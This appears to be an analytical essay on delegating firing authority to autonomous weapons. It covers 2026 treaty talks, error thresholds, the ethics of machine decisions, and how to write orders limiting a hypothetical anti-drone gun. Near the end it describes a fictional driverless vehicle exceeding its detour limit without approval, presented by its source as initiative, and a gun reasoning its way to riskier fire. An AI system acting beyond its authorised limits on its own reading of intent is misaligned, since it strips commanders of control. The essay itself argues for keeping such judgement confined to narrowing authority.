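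The adopted elements cover weapons that may kill and can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude weapons when the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and timing. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that under these elements, states should keep the covered weapons under responsible human command and control, limit their targets, duration, area and scale, and be able to stop them where feasible. States should also take steps against automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

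The gun probably fits this description on the raid night but not in the quiet month, when the supervisor chooses each target and approves each shot. Its limits on range, direction and rounds already serve several of the measures. The time limit is less clear, since the staff have not said when the raid-night authority ends.

### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with firmer limits. The experts' draft of July 2026 would have prohibited using a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC (2026) linked this prohibition to the draft's requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The text adopted in September omitted the prohibition, even though the ICRC said the prohibition had broad support.

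That ban would have come closer than anything else in these texts to setting a competence threshold, although it contained no number. The base's classifier is unpredictable with unfamiliar drones, but the turret's steel stop and the limit on rounds make the gun's effects much easier to anticipate. The gun could therefore be easier to justify than an armed drone that has a more accurate classifier but can fly anywhere over a town.

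The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. In a paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", meaning inherently military things such as tanks. A school that soldiers use as a barracks becomes a military objective through its use, so the proposal would bar autonomous weapons from attacking it.

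This restriction would cause the base more difficulty than the ban on targeting people. An enemy who buys the same quadcopter as the local surveyors and uses it to watch the base arguably makes it a military objective by use. An attached warhead might make it one by nature, but the camera may not show the warhead at 2 kilometres. A strict reading could therefore require the supervisor to approve attacks on the cheap drones that arrive in the largest numbers. It would also protect the surveyors, whose drones the computer is most likely to mistake for the enemy's.

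### The conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, endorsed the experts' elements and gave the group two more years to develop an instrument from them. The previous mandate covered only "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

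The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. The experts will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, with a recommendation on whether it should become a binding protocol. The United States had proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. 日本時事新聞 reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a draft protocol within a year and 25 days of meetings to write it. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a recommendation for binding rules.

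According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" that keeps a binding treaty possible, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to produce a complete instrument, but the governments that resisted binding rules in November can resist them again in 2028.

### Binding rules or existing law

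Many countries support binding rules, but some of the main arms producers do not. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. At the conference, about 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

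Supporters of a treaty argue that existing duties are hard to apply when a machine chooses the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will strike, when or where. A court might then struggle to decide what that person should have foreseen. The UN human rights office also warns that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. A national policy is also a weak substitute for a treaty if a government can order it to be revised within 90 days.

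Opponents answer that humanitarian law already governs all these weapons. In its paper for the conference, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy used properly can reduce the danger to civilians. It added that states can apply a non-binding document at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology changes. Japan argued in 2024 for "effective rules" that include the states with advanced technology. If the base's country joined a strict protocol and its enemy did not, only the base's country would have to restrict its guns.

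The American case for flexibility is strong on technical details, because an error rate written into a treaty this year could soon be too lenient or meaningless. It is weaker against a ban on targeting people, which rests largely on moral and legal objections that better classifiers may not remove. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war, but only 111 states had joined the protocol by May 2026. The result in Geneva may change little for a gun that shoots at drones over an empty heath, but it could decide whether a force may ever let the armed drone choose the man on the roof as a target.

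| Text | What it fixes | Force in early December 2026 | What it requires of the base's gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict, including Article 36 | Duties on people and a review procedure; no level or threshold | Binding law; Article 36 binds parties to the Protocol | A legal review before service, and lawful targets and feasible precautions in each attack |
| Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense) | A procedure; no level or threshold | US department policy; latest public version from 2023 | Realistic tests, trained operators and a means of stopping it; no senior review while its use fits the exemption |
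| Senate committee's provisions (Arms Control Association) | A procedure and a minimum of human supervision; no threshold | Committee draft; not law in that form | A way to intervene, monitoring data for the supervisor and records of how it selected targets |
| British policy and JSP 936 | A procedure and some human involvement; no exact level or threshold | Ministry policy | Human involvement suited to the context, an assessment of risks and named accountable people |
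| NATO's principles | None of these | Political commitment | Tests within defined uses and a means of switching it off |
| China's 2022 paper | A ban on an extreme combination of features; no threshold | National position | Continued human control and a means of stopping it |
| Russia's position | None of these | National position | Nothing beyond existing law |
| Experts' elements (日本時事新聞) | General measures; no exact level or threshold | Endorsed, but not binding | On raid nights, limits on targets, area, time and scale, a means of stopping it where feasible, and steps against automation bias |
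| Red Cross proposals (ICRC) | Bans on some targets and on unpredictable weapons; no numerical threshold | Proposal | No autonomous fire at people, predictable effects, and perhaps human selection of ordinary commercial drones |

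## Deciding how much authority a tested system receives

None of those texts gives the base a minimum accuracy that the gun must reach before it may fire without approval, so somebody has to choose one. The testers can estimate what will happen at each level of authority, but their estimates can't determine how much harm is acceptable.

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses the term "tolerance level" for the reliability that a system must reach. For a bridge, that might mean carrying 5-ton vehicles for 100 years and surviving a moderate earthquake. Whoever sets the level has to weigh the cost of a stronger bridge against its value, the harm if it collapses and who would suffer it, so the choice is partly a moral judgement. For a weapon, a staff could set an error threshold, compare the machine with people, or keep a person in charge unless the weapon falls under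 a listed exception.

### A fixed threshold

Suppose the base's superiors decide that firing at something harmless is 20 times as bad as letting a hostile drone through. Let p be the probability that an object labelled hostile really is hostile. The expected harm is 20(1 − p) if the gun fires and p if it holds fire, so firing is better when:

p > 20(1 − p)

p > 20/21 = 95.2%

For any other weight W, the threshold is W/(W + 1).

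Precision is 49% in the quiet month, so the gun fails badly, and 99% on the raid night, so it passes. If the false alarm rate in the raid were 5% instead of 1%, the computer would label 47.5 hostile drones and 2.5 harmless objects as hostile. Precision would then be 95.0%, and the gun would narrowly fail.

The same weight also requires far more evidence in the quiet month than on the raid night. With a 5% miss rate, the gun can have a false alarm rate of up to 4.75% on the raid night, but only about 0.048% in the quiet month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is within these limits, testers would need 62 harmless objects without a false alarm for the raid night and about 6,200 for the quiet month. A base that cannot run 6,200 trials should keep human approval in the quiet month, even if its officers suspect that the machine is good enough.

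Average precision can hide doubtful shots among easy ones. On the raid night, an object with a well-calibrated score of 0.95 is hostile with odds of 19 to 1, just short of the required 20 to 1. Under the staff's draft limits, the computer would still label it hostile, and average precision would still be 99%. The staff should therefore apply the 20-to-1 threshold to each object's score by raising the cut-off for a hostile label slightly, to 0.96.

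A gun that passes the threshold is better than one that never fires, but another arrangement may be better still. The next table uses the earlier results for the supervisor and the computer together, and counts each missed drone as 1 and each harmless object fired at as 20. Lower totals are better.

| Arrangement | Quiet month | Ten-minute raid |
|---|---|---|
| The gun never fires | 10.0 | 50.0 |
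| Computer alone | 198.5 | 12.5 |
| Supervisor's approval required | 40.6 | 32.0 |
| Supervisor has a veto | 40.6 | 10.2 |

In the raid, the computer does slightly better with a supervisor's veto than alone, so passing the threshold is no reason to remove the supervisor. In the quiet month, however, even if she approves every shot, the gun fires at two harmless objects to stop nine drones, and by this calculation the base would do better never to fire it.

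The staff can fix this with the stricter setting, which cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% but raises the miss rate to 15%. If her approval is also required, the gun would fire at an average of 0.2 harmless objects a month and let 1.9 drones through, for a total of 5.9. This assumes that she still catches 80% of the wrong labels, although the remaining errors may be harder to spot. To meet the threshold, she would have to catch at least about 60%.

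### What the calculation leaves out

The weight of 20 is a moral and legal choice, and it currently applies equally to a gull and an air ambulance. On the raid night, the stricter setting would cut the computer's total from 12.5 to 8.5 by letting five more armed drones through to spare about one harmless object every two nights. That trade is bad if the object is usually a gull, but it may be good if the object often has people on board. The staff should therefore use separate weights for crewed aircraft and other harmless objects. If they weighted a crewed aircraft at 1,000, firing would require 99.9% certainty, which the base's tests could hardly establish. That supports requiring the supervisor's approval to fire on anything large or fast enough to carry a crew.

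A system with a good ratio can also make many wrongful engagements. Over 100 raid nights, the computer alone would fire at about 50 harmless objects while keeping its precision of 99%. The Defense Science Board noticed this problem with Patriot in 2003. With 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could kill somebody. At one wrongful shootdown per million observations, two million observations would produce two on average. A commander should limit the expected number of wrongful engagements as well as the ratio.

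When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat that person as one. It makes a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The Protocol doesn't express doubt as a percentage. If a commander judged a wrongful killing to be only four times as bad as a missed attacker, the formula would allow an attack on somebody with nearly a one-in-five chance of being a civilian. The legal rule exists to prevent that kind of trade-off, so the base should not use the formula to decide whether the armed drone may attack the man on the roof.

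The commander must also recognise a raid before giving the gun its raid-night authority, because precision falls back to 49% on a night when only one of the 100 objects is hostile. An average over many nights would hide this drop. The gun fires so many correct shots in a real raid that its average would still pass the threshold if the commander gave it raid-night authority whenever the chance of a raid was above about one in three. The commander should therefore not rely on the average, but require confirmation from a source other than the gun's own computer, such as a neighbouring radar.

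### Comparing the machine with people

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed that an autonomous weapon need only perform better than the average human soldier. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he based his view of soldiers mainly on a 2006 US Army medical study from the Iraq War. Troops in that study admitted to war crimes, had seen others that nobody reported, and often did not know what counted as a war crime. These findings are a serious argument for machines that cannot act out of anger or revenge. The argument is weaker for an air-defence gun, because the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft did so by mistake.

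The comparison can also set the standard too low. In the quiet month, 49% of the objects that the computer labels hostile are hostile, compared with 23% for the supervisor working alone. The computer is clearly better but still far too inaccurate to fire by itself. Outperforming a person justifies letting a machine decide only when one of them has to fire, and in the quiet month the base can hold fire.

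The staff must also choose which people to compare the system with. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, ask for at least the performance of a competent and conscientious soldier, which is more demanding than Arkin's average. Even after the staff choose a standard, it may be hard to tell whether the system or the person performs better. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers cannot clearly rank against human drivers across a range of situations.

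*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* proposes a better comparison, between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. Reliability depends on the task, the surroundings and the crew. For example, a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source will predictably hit a civilian transmitter if its crew fires it near one, and the article treats this as the crew's error. The base could run the same mock raid twice with the same supervisor, once with the new gun and once with the old, manually aimed one. This would show whether the new gun improved or worsened the results, but not whether those results were acceptable.

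### Human control by default

Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default require a person to choose the target, which is level 1 or 2 on their five-level scale of human control. States could agree on exceptions for particular kinds of weapons and uses. Each exception would be an if-then rule that sets the level of control based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works.

Besides the veto for defensive weapons such as Iron Dome, they suggest exceptions at level 3. A person's approval might be enough for targets that people selected in advance, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Approval would also be the minimum for attacks on people in places without civilians, so that somebody can check whether a target is wounded or surrendering. But if a weapon loiters, swarms or makes decisions it has learned from data, this should always count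 in favour of level 1 or 2.

The base's gun is hard to place under these rules. It is defensive and shoots at uncrewed drones, which favours a veto, but it relies on a learned classifier, and hobbyists use the same airspace. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say how much each factor should count. If states had not agreed on an exception, the supervisor would have to choose every target in a raid, and at least 31 of the 50 drones would get through.

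A default has the advantage of covering weapons nobody has thought about yet because, like Gillespie's authorised power, it forbids anything not expressly permitted. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want states to tell one another about their exceptions and justify them, which would make it harder to widen a weapon's authority quietly.

But a default with exceptions doesn't measure competence. A gun with a 1% false alarm rate and one with a 10% rate would get the same authority level if they had the same purpose, setting and design. The base could use the exceptions to decide which levels are allowed for the gun, and then use the threshold to decide whether this particular gun performs well enough for one of them. Comparing it with the old gun and its crew would be a useful check on both.

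### Whether competence can justify authority

If a machine makes fewer mistakes than any available person, keeping a person in charge would lead to more deaths, so the machine should decide. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that opponents must show that their objections outweigh the strong moral reasons for the technology. This argument is powerful for the gun on a raid night, because every delay lets armed drones through.

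The safety case covers only part of the dispute. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2021) distinguishes effective human control, which concerns safety and reliability, from "meaningful" human control, which also involves legal and moral responsibility. Objections that go beyond safety would remain even if a machine never mistook a harmless object for a hostile one and never missed a hostile one. A person would still have to judge proportionality, because that question has no correct answer.

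The objection from human dignity would apply even to a machine that attacked only lawful targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people under attack from a machine could never appeal to the shared humanity of somebody on the other side. But artillery and cruise missiles also give their victims no chance to appeal. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. One possible answer is that somebody chose the cruise missile's target, but this depends on how specific that choice was. Amoroso and Tamburrini extend the dignity principle to decisions about property, which would seem to include drones. Since they would allow Iron Dome to operate with only a human veto, they can't regard every attack on an object as an affront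 to dignity.

The objection from moral agency also applies to strongly autonomous weapons whose moral decisions are as good as a human's. The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object to such weapons because machines cannot act for the right reasons. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* explains their argument and rejects it. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers sometimes kill for the wrong reasons, so a machine that cannot have wrong reasons may be preferable to soldiers who probably, but not certainly, have the right ones. This is a good reply to anyone who compares machines with ideal soldiers, but it doesn't show that having no reasons is as good as having the right ones. The disagreement also depends partly on whether the reasons of the person who deployed the machine can count instead.

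An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute raises a related objection based on reciprocity. It says that machines will always stand in an unequal relationship with humans, however much AI improves, and so can never have the same duties in war. The article accepts that a ban would be hard to defend if the weapons reduced casualties by even 10%, but argues that military strategy causes most unlawful deaths and that forces can change it. That is a reason to improve strategy, but not to reject the machines if they would save additional lives.

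Only some accountability remains when a machine makes the decision. The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. He argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible, because the designers built it to act in ways they could not predict, the commander did not control its choice, and nobody can punish a machine. Simpson and Müller reply with the case of commanders who arm children. Even if a child is nearly competent to handle a weapon, the adult who supplied it is still to blame. This reply works well when people know that the machine may fail.

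The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers it certain that robots will sometimes make mistakes, such as a wrongful bombing, though it accepts that this worry would disappear if they never erred. Even with a perfect machine, somebody would have to answer for the decision to use it, because an accurate weapon can still carry out an unlawful order.

The objection from legitimate authority rests on the traditional view that only such an authority, usually a state, may start a war. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) imagines weapons that a state leaves running in peacetime, which detect a real threat and attack it before any official knows. The state could claim that it authorised the weapons in advance. One could also argue that whoever can fight an otherwise just war effectively should do so. But Phillips gives the traditional view's answer, that the people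 in whose name a war begins should be able to veto it, and a weapon's accuracy does not give them that veto.

This objection matters little for the gun once the base's country is at war and a commander has set the gun's limits. It matters more on a tense border in peacetime, where correctly shooting down a foreign drone could start a war. A commander there may need the government's permission before giving the gun any authority to fire, however good its test results are.

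Because the gun attacks machines over an empty heath, its competence can largely justify its authority, provided that a responsible person grants that authority. In the case of the man on the roof, a better classifier would reduce the danger to his neighbours, but it would not answer the objections about dignity and moral agency, and it could not settle how much harm to the neighbours would be excessive. These are reasons to keep a person in charge of the decision to attack, even if the machine comes to shoot more accurately than a person.

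### Who accepts the remaining risk

Even with the supervisor's veto, the base would fire at something harmless on about one raid night in three. Somebody has to accept that risk in writing before the first raid. That acceptance would not come from the American senior review, because the gun is exempt from the review while it stays in its defensive role.

Simpson and Müller think the central moral question about such weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly. The gun protects people inside the base, but its false alarms mainly endanger surveyors, hobbyists and pilots outside, who may get no benefit from it and never agreed to the risk. The base commander may therefore give too little weight to wrongful engagements. The regional commander is better placed to accept the risk, being responsible for the surrounding airspace as well as the base. That officer must also have the power to refuse,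 since otherwise the signature would be a formality.

The bridge example shows why different people should build, test and use the gun. An engineer builds the bridge to the required strength, a public official inspects it, and drivers obey the weight limit. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a 5-ton bridge and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and the inspector probably is too. At the base, the supplier is responsible for a defective classifier, the testers for passing it carelessly, and the base commander for using the gun in fog after the testers ruled that out.

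The supplier, the developer and the user each have a reason to accept weak evidence. The supplier wants to sell the gun, and the user wants protection before the next raid. A developer who tests her own classifier may repeat the assumptions she made when she built it. If one person held all three roles, that person would have all of these reasons, and nobody else would be well placed to catch the mistakes.

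Separate testers don't solve the problem if the buyer writes an easy test. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2005), judged systems against criteria that the sponsoring military services had written and a joint council had validated. The base's testers could honestly pass a gun that met its false-alarm requirement, even if that requirement was far too lenient. Whoever set the requirement would be responsible for that mistake, so the regional commander should sign the weights and thresholds before the trials begin.

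Sometimes a system will cause harm although nobody has done anything wrong. Simpson and Müller describe a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations cannot show whether the drug meets that standard. The company is still responsible because it sells a drug it knows can cause harm, but it may not be to blame. Similarly, if the gun destroys a surveyor's drone while working within its accepted error rate, the regional commander should have to explain the decision and ensure the surveyor is compensated, even if the decision was reasonable.

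Based on the evidence so far, the regional commander approves level 3 for firing in the quiet month, with the stricter setting. For raids in clear air, the commander approves level 4 but still requires the supervisor's approval for firing on anything that might have people on board. The commander refuses level 5 for firing because the supervisor's veto prevented enough harm in the tests to justify the extra drones it let through.

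## Writing the authority into command and control rules

The regional commander has decided how much authority to give the gun, but the supervisor who comes on duty at midnight still has no order to follow. She needs to know what the gun will do if she does nothing, and the engagement manager needs the same information in numbers. Armed forces already use several kinds of orders to limit their weapons, and each can state part of the commander's decision.

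### Orders that already limit weapons

Rules of engagement set out the broadest part of the gun's authority. Cherry and Johnson write that these rules can restrict an autonomous weapon's targets, range, time on station and munitions. The base's rules could therefore let the gun attack only uncrewed aircraft, and require a person's approval for every shot outside a raid. But Cherry and Johnson describe such rules as boundaries on the use of force, not tactical instructions, so a rule written for a whole force will not specify a score of 0.96 or a particular heath.

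A weapons control status is much shorter and can reach every crew within seconds. It works because trained crews know what "positively identified as hostile" means, but a computer has to be given a number. At the base, "weapons tight" can mean firing only at targets that score 0.96 or above.

"Weapons free" is harder to translate. If the whole region goes to "free", the gun could follow by firing at everything its computer has not labelled harmless. In the tests, the computer labelled 90% of harmless objects and 1% of hostile drones as harmless. On the raid night, the gun would therefore fire at 49.5 hostile drones and 5 harmless objects. Its precision would be 91%, below the required 95.2%. If hitting a harmless object counts 20 times as much as missing a drone, the total harm would be 100.5, about twice what it would be if the gun never fired. The staff should keep the gun under "tight"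 even when the human crews around it go to "free".

Identification criteria define what makes an object hostile, and a machine can apply only those its sensors or records can check. The base could require a score of at least 0.96, no friendly reply to an electronic request for identification, and no match on the list of friendly flights. A machine will not skip these checks under pressure, as people sometimes do. In 2015 American forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues blame poor intelligence, poor communication, and a failure to positively identify the target before the strike. But software would also have bombed the hospital if somebody had entered it as a confirmed target.

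Engagement zones are easier for machines to follow, because a gun can check its own bearing without recognising anything. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, treats limits on area and time as the minimum a commander needs. Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. Its commander keeps it on stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and sets up roadblocks. She saves her helicopters for the towns, because their pilots can tell fighters from civilians better than the weapon can. If she wants the weapon closer to a town, she can add no-fire areas around hospitals and religious buildings. American forces already store such areas in digital systems that a weapon might be able to read.

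Target lists give forces authority to attack particular things. In the American targeting process, as Cherry and Johnson describe it, staff check each proposed target against the law and the rules of engagement. They then put it on either an unrestricted list or a list that states what forces may do to it. Other staff compare the available weapons and estimate the civilian harm, and the commander approves, changes or rejects the planned attack. This process works for a missile aimed at a known bridge. Nobody at the base knows which drones will come, so its list can only name types, and the classifier decides whether a particular object belongs to one of them.

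### Engagement instructions on ships

Operators of Aegis, the American ship air-defence system, write doctrine statements that its computers can read directly. Each statement sets conditions and the automatic action to take against any target that meets them. An invented example is: "If an object within 20 kilometres approaches faster than 250 metres a second and gives no friendly reply, engage it." The US Navy specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires manuals to explain how crews enter doctrine by hand to select and adjust a ship's automated reactions. A ship's officers can therefore change what the system may do without rewriting its programs.

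This is the best existing model for the base, because the same text is both the order and the setting. The staff can also test it against recorded raids. But a doctrine statement's conditions can be too broad. Those in the invented example would fit a friendly fighter with a broken transponder as well as a missile, which is roughly how a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003. Several statements may also be active at once, and one may permit a shot that the writer of another meant to prevent.

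A single switch for automatic mode can also delegate too much authority. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, describes a related ship self-defence system that normally recommends an attack to its operators. In automatic mode, the system can fire weapons, jam the attacker, release a decoy or combine these responses. Each response should have its own authority level, because firing a missile by mistake can kill an aircrew, a far more serious error than wasting a decoy. The base's jammer and gun therefore need separate orders.

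### The order for the base's gun

A complete delegation brings the contents of these orders together for one decision. It states:

1. which decision the machine may take, and its authority level in words;
2. the types of target;
3. the area;
4. when the authority begins and ends;
5. the greatest number of engagements;
6. the conditions that must hold;
7. who delegates the decision;
8. who may widen the authority and who may narrow it;
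9. what the machine does if it loses contact with its supervisor;
10. what the system records.

The staff draft the following order for the decision to fire. It has one setting for the quiet month and another for raids.

| | Quiet setting | Raid setting |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and level | Fire the gun. The computer proposes each shot and waits for the supervisor's approval (level 3) | Fire the gun. The gun fires unless the supervisor vetoes (level 4), but needs her approval for anything large or fast enough to carry a crew |
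| Targets | Uncrewed aircraft that the computer labels hostile at the stricter threshold | Uncrewed aircraft that score 0.96 or above |
| Area | Over the heath, within 1,500 metres | The same |
| Time | 30 days | Four hours, then back to the quiet setting |
| Number | Two bursts of 20 rounds at each object | The same, at no more than 60 objects. The last 100 rounds in the magazine need her approval |
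| Conditions | Clear air and an empty heath. In fog the supervisor identifies targets herself | Clear air, an empty heath, the base's own drones on the ground, and confirmation of the raid from outside the gun's own computer |
| Delegated by | The regional commander | The regional commander sets the limits, and the base commander puts them into force |
| Widening | Only the regional commander may loosen these limits | The same |
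| Narrowing | The supervisor, the base commander or the engagement manager, at any time | The same |
| Lost contact | Hold fire, keep tracking and sound an alarm | The same |
| Record | The order in force, software version, sensor data, scores, approvals, rounds fired, and who changed what and when | The same, with vetoes |

The limit of 60 objects is above the 48 that the computer labels hostile in an average raid. A gun that reaches the limit is facing either a much larger raid than the staff expected or something its computer has mistaken for drones, such as a flock of birds. In either case, the base commander should look at the situation before the gun continues firing without approval.

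The staff's earlier limits gave the supervisor ten seconds to veto a shot. But the gun may not fire until a drone is within 1,500 metres, and a drone that the computer labels at 2,500 metres takes 20 seconds to get that close. The order lets her veto the shot until the drone comes into range, and gives her at least ten seconds if the computer labels it late. This often doubles her time without delaying a shot.

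The entry on lost contact follows from the regional commander's refusal of level 5, since a gun that nobody could veto would be acting alone. But an enemy who can break the connection can stop the gun from firing, so the base needs a second screen on a separate cable. Miller wants to let commanders choose beforehand whether a weapon continues or stops when jamming cuts it off. A commander could reasonably let a weapon continue over open sea if the mission would have been lawful without supervision.

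Only the base commander, or a deputy named in the order, may change the gun from quiet to raid. The supervisor may request the change but not make it. In the ten-minute raid, requiring the supervisor's approval leaves about 28 more drones unattacked than giving her a veto, so if the drones arrive evenly, each minute of delay in making the change leaves nearly three more unattacked. The order therefore requires the commander or the deputy to answer within one minute whenever intelligence warns of a raid. Letting the supervisor make the change would save that minute, but she sees mainly the computer's picture, and the change depends on confirmation from another source.

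Before the order takes effect, the commander should check that the supervisor understands it and that the engagement manager applies it as intended. The supervisor can explain it back, as subordinates in the US Army do. The engagement manager could print the order back word for word and still apply it wrongly, so the staff should load the order, replay 50 recorded objects and show the commander which ones the gun would have fired at.

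### Advance control directives

The Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a much fuller document, the advance control directive. In it, a commander would record in advance what an autonomous system may do when nobody can direct it. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

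Devitt considers situations where one person may have to answer for many machines at once, for a machine that acts faster than people can think, or for one that does so little for so long that its supervisor stops paying attention. She proposes that commanders, lawyers, engineers and other specialists work through the decisions at a human pace in a simulator, where staff can slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds or speed up an undersea patrol that lasts weeks. The commander then signs the result.

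She suggests that a directive should contain:

- a general description of the system, including its weaknesses;
- the terrain, weather and other conditions of use;
- the missions it covers and their limits;
- the legal obligations and other rules that apply;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- the division of responsibility between the manufacturer, the commander and any subordinates;
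- safety procedures;
- instructions for a damaged machine and its recovery;
- the records that the system must keep.

The base's order gives the limits but not the reasons for them, such as the judgement that hitting something harmless is 20 times as bad as missing a drone. A new commander who knew that reason could tell when the limits no longer made sense. The order also doesn't state what the supplier and the commander are each accountable for, which anyone holding an enquiry would want to know.

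Devitt adds that commanders must take responsibility for what a machine fails to do. In her example, an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat and could help the people on it, but doing so would reveal the vessel's position. A directive that lists only permitted attacks doesn't cover this situation, so the vessel would probably sail on.

She acknowledges the weakness of her model. Advance care directives have been in use for more than 40 years, and she cites extensive evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness rarely follows the course a patient imagined. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. This helps with predictable tasks, such as jamming a drone over a heath. But there may be nobody to guide a machine in a case its directive doesn't cover, whereas a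 patient's family and doctors can at least ask what the patient would have wanted.

A signature also means little if the commander did not understand what it covered. Devitt argues that commanders cannot be morally responsible for what they authorise if they receive only part of the relevant information, selected to serve somebody's agenda. If the supplier showed the base commander only the 99% precision from the raid night, the commander's signature on an order for the quiet month would mean very little.

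### Control as command

Miller and others would not require a person to control each shot. Miller notes that commanders have never controlled every pull of a trigger, and proposes to define meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. Commanders would have to understand the weapon's abilities, be able to limit where and when it operates, and be able to investigate when it does something unexpected. CNAS considers human judgement sufficient when a machine's attack follows directly from a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. It argues that requiring approval for every later step can be absurd, since the 40 small munitions of a CBU-105 would need 40 operators, each with a few seconds to decide.

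The argument is convincing for munitions that strike seconds after release. It weakens as time passes, because the facts behind the commander's decision may have changed. People could walk onto the heath during a four-hour authority for the base's gun.

Hepworth and colleagues go further and apply mission command to machines. They reproduce an assessment of which of its requirements a machine can meet. In that assessment, a machine can be competent and accept risk, but it cannot take part in mutual trust. The ratings for understanding, initiative and following a commander's intent are all "Yes and No".

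Their fictional example is a driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but its message is delayed, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves when the message arrives. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a commander would expect from a human team.

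### People on the heath

Suppose a child goes missing near the base on a raid night. A rescue team walks onto the heath and sends up a small drone with a heat-sensing camera. This model is new to the computer, which scores it at 0.97. The drone is small, the air is clear and the raid setting is in force, so the gun will fire unless the supervisor vetoes it. The gun's rounds could come down among the searchers. The order requires the heath to be empty, but the staff forgot to say who or what should check.

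An advance control directive would stop the gun if the staff had recorded what the heath normally looks like to the sensors. Devitt wants autonomous systems to compare what they detect with the information in the directive. If the directive listed no movement as normal, the gun could hold fire when a ground radar detected the searchers, without recognising them as a rescue team. The staff have to foresee that people might be on the heath, though not that a child might go missing, and give the gun a way to detect them. Otherwise the directive would fail as the order did.

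A machine that worked from the commander's intent might do better. A sergeant ordered to protect the base without endangering bystanders would stop firing when she saw torches on the heath, and a sufficiently capable machine might do the same. But its freedom to interpret could also make things worse. The driverless vehicle exceeded its limit because it judged that the commander would want the soldier saved. A gun could judge that the commander would rather endanger four searchers than lose the fuel store and everyone near it.

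A machine should therefore be able to use its reading of its commander's intent only to narrow its authority to use force. It may hold fire if it judges that the commander would probably object, but judging that the commander would probably agree does not authorize it to fire. The same rule would be bad for the wounded soldier, since the vehicle would have to wait at the fallen tree. A commander can allow for that in the order, for example by permitting a detour of up to 15% when nobody answers, because exceeding a limit on travel time is far less dangerous than exceeding a limit on fire.

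The supervisor is more likely than either kind of instruction to save the searchers, but only if somebody tells her about them. The order should therefore give the police and rescue services a telephone number that reaches her directly.

### The American targeting doctrine of 2026

The revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 could eventually affect how commanders write such orders. According to Bloomberg News, which reviewed the unpublished text, a new chapter on the future foresees AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. The chapter also suggests that faster warfare and enemy AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

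The text also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says that the moral and legal dilemmas require unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. An appendix adds that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use.

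The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This does not contradict the disputed passage, which is about the future, because the reply describes only present practice. The reply is harder to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, unless the department does not count their software as AI.

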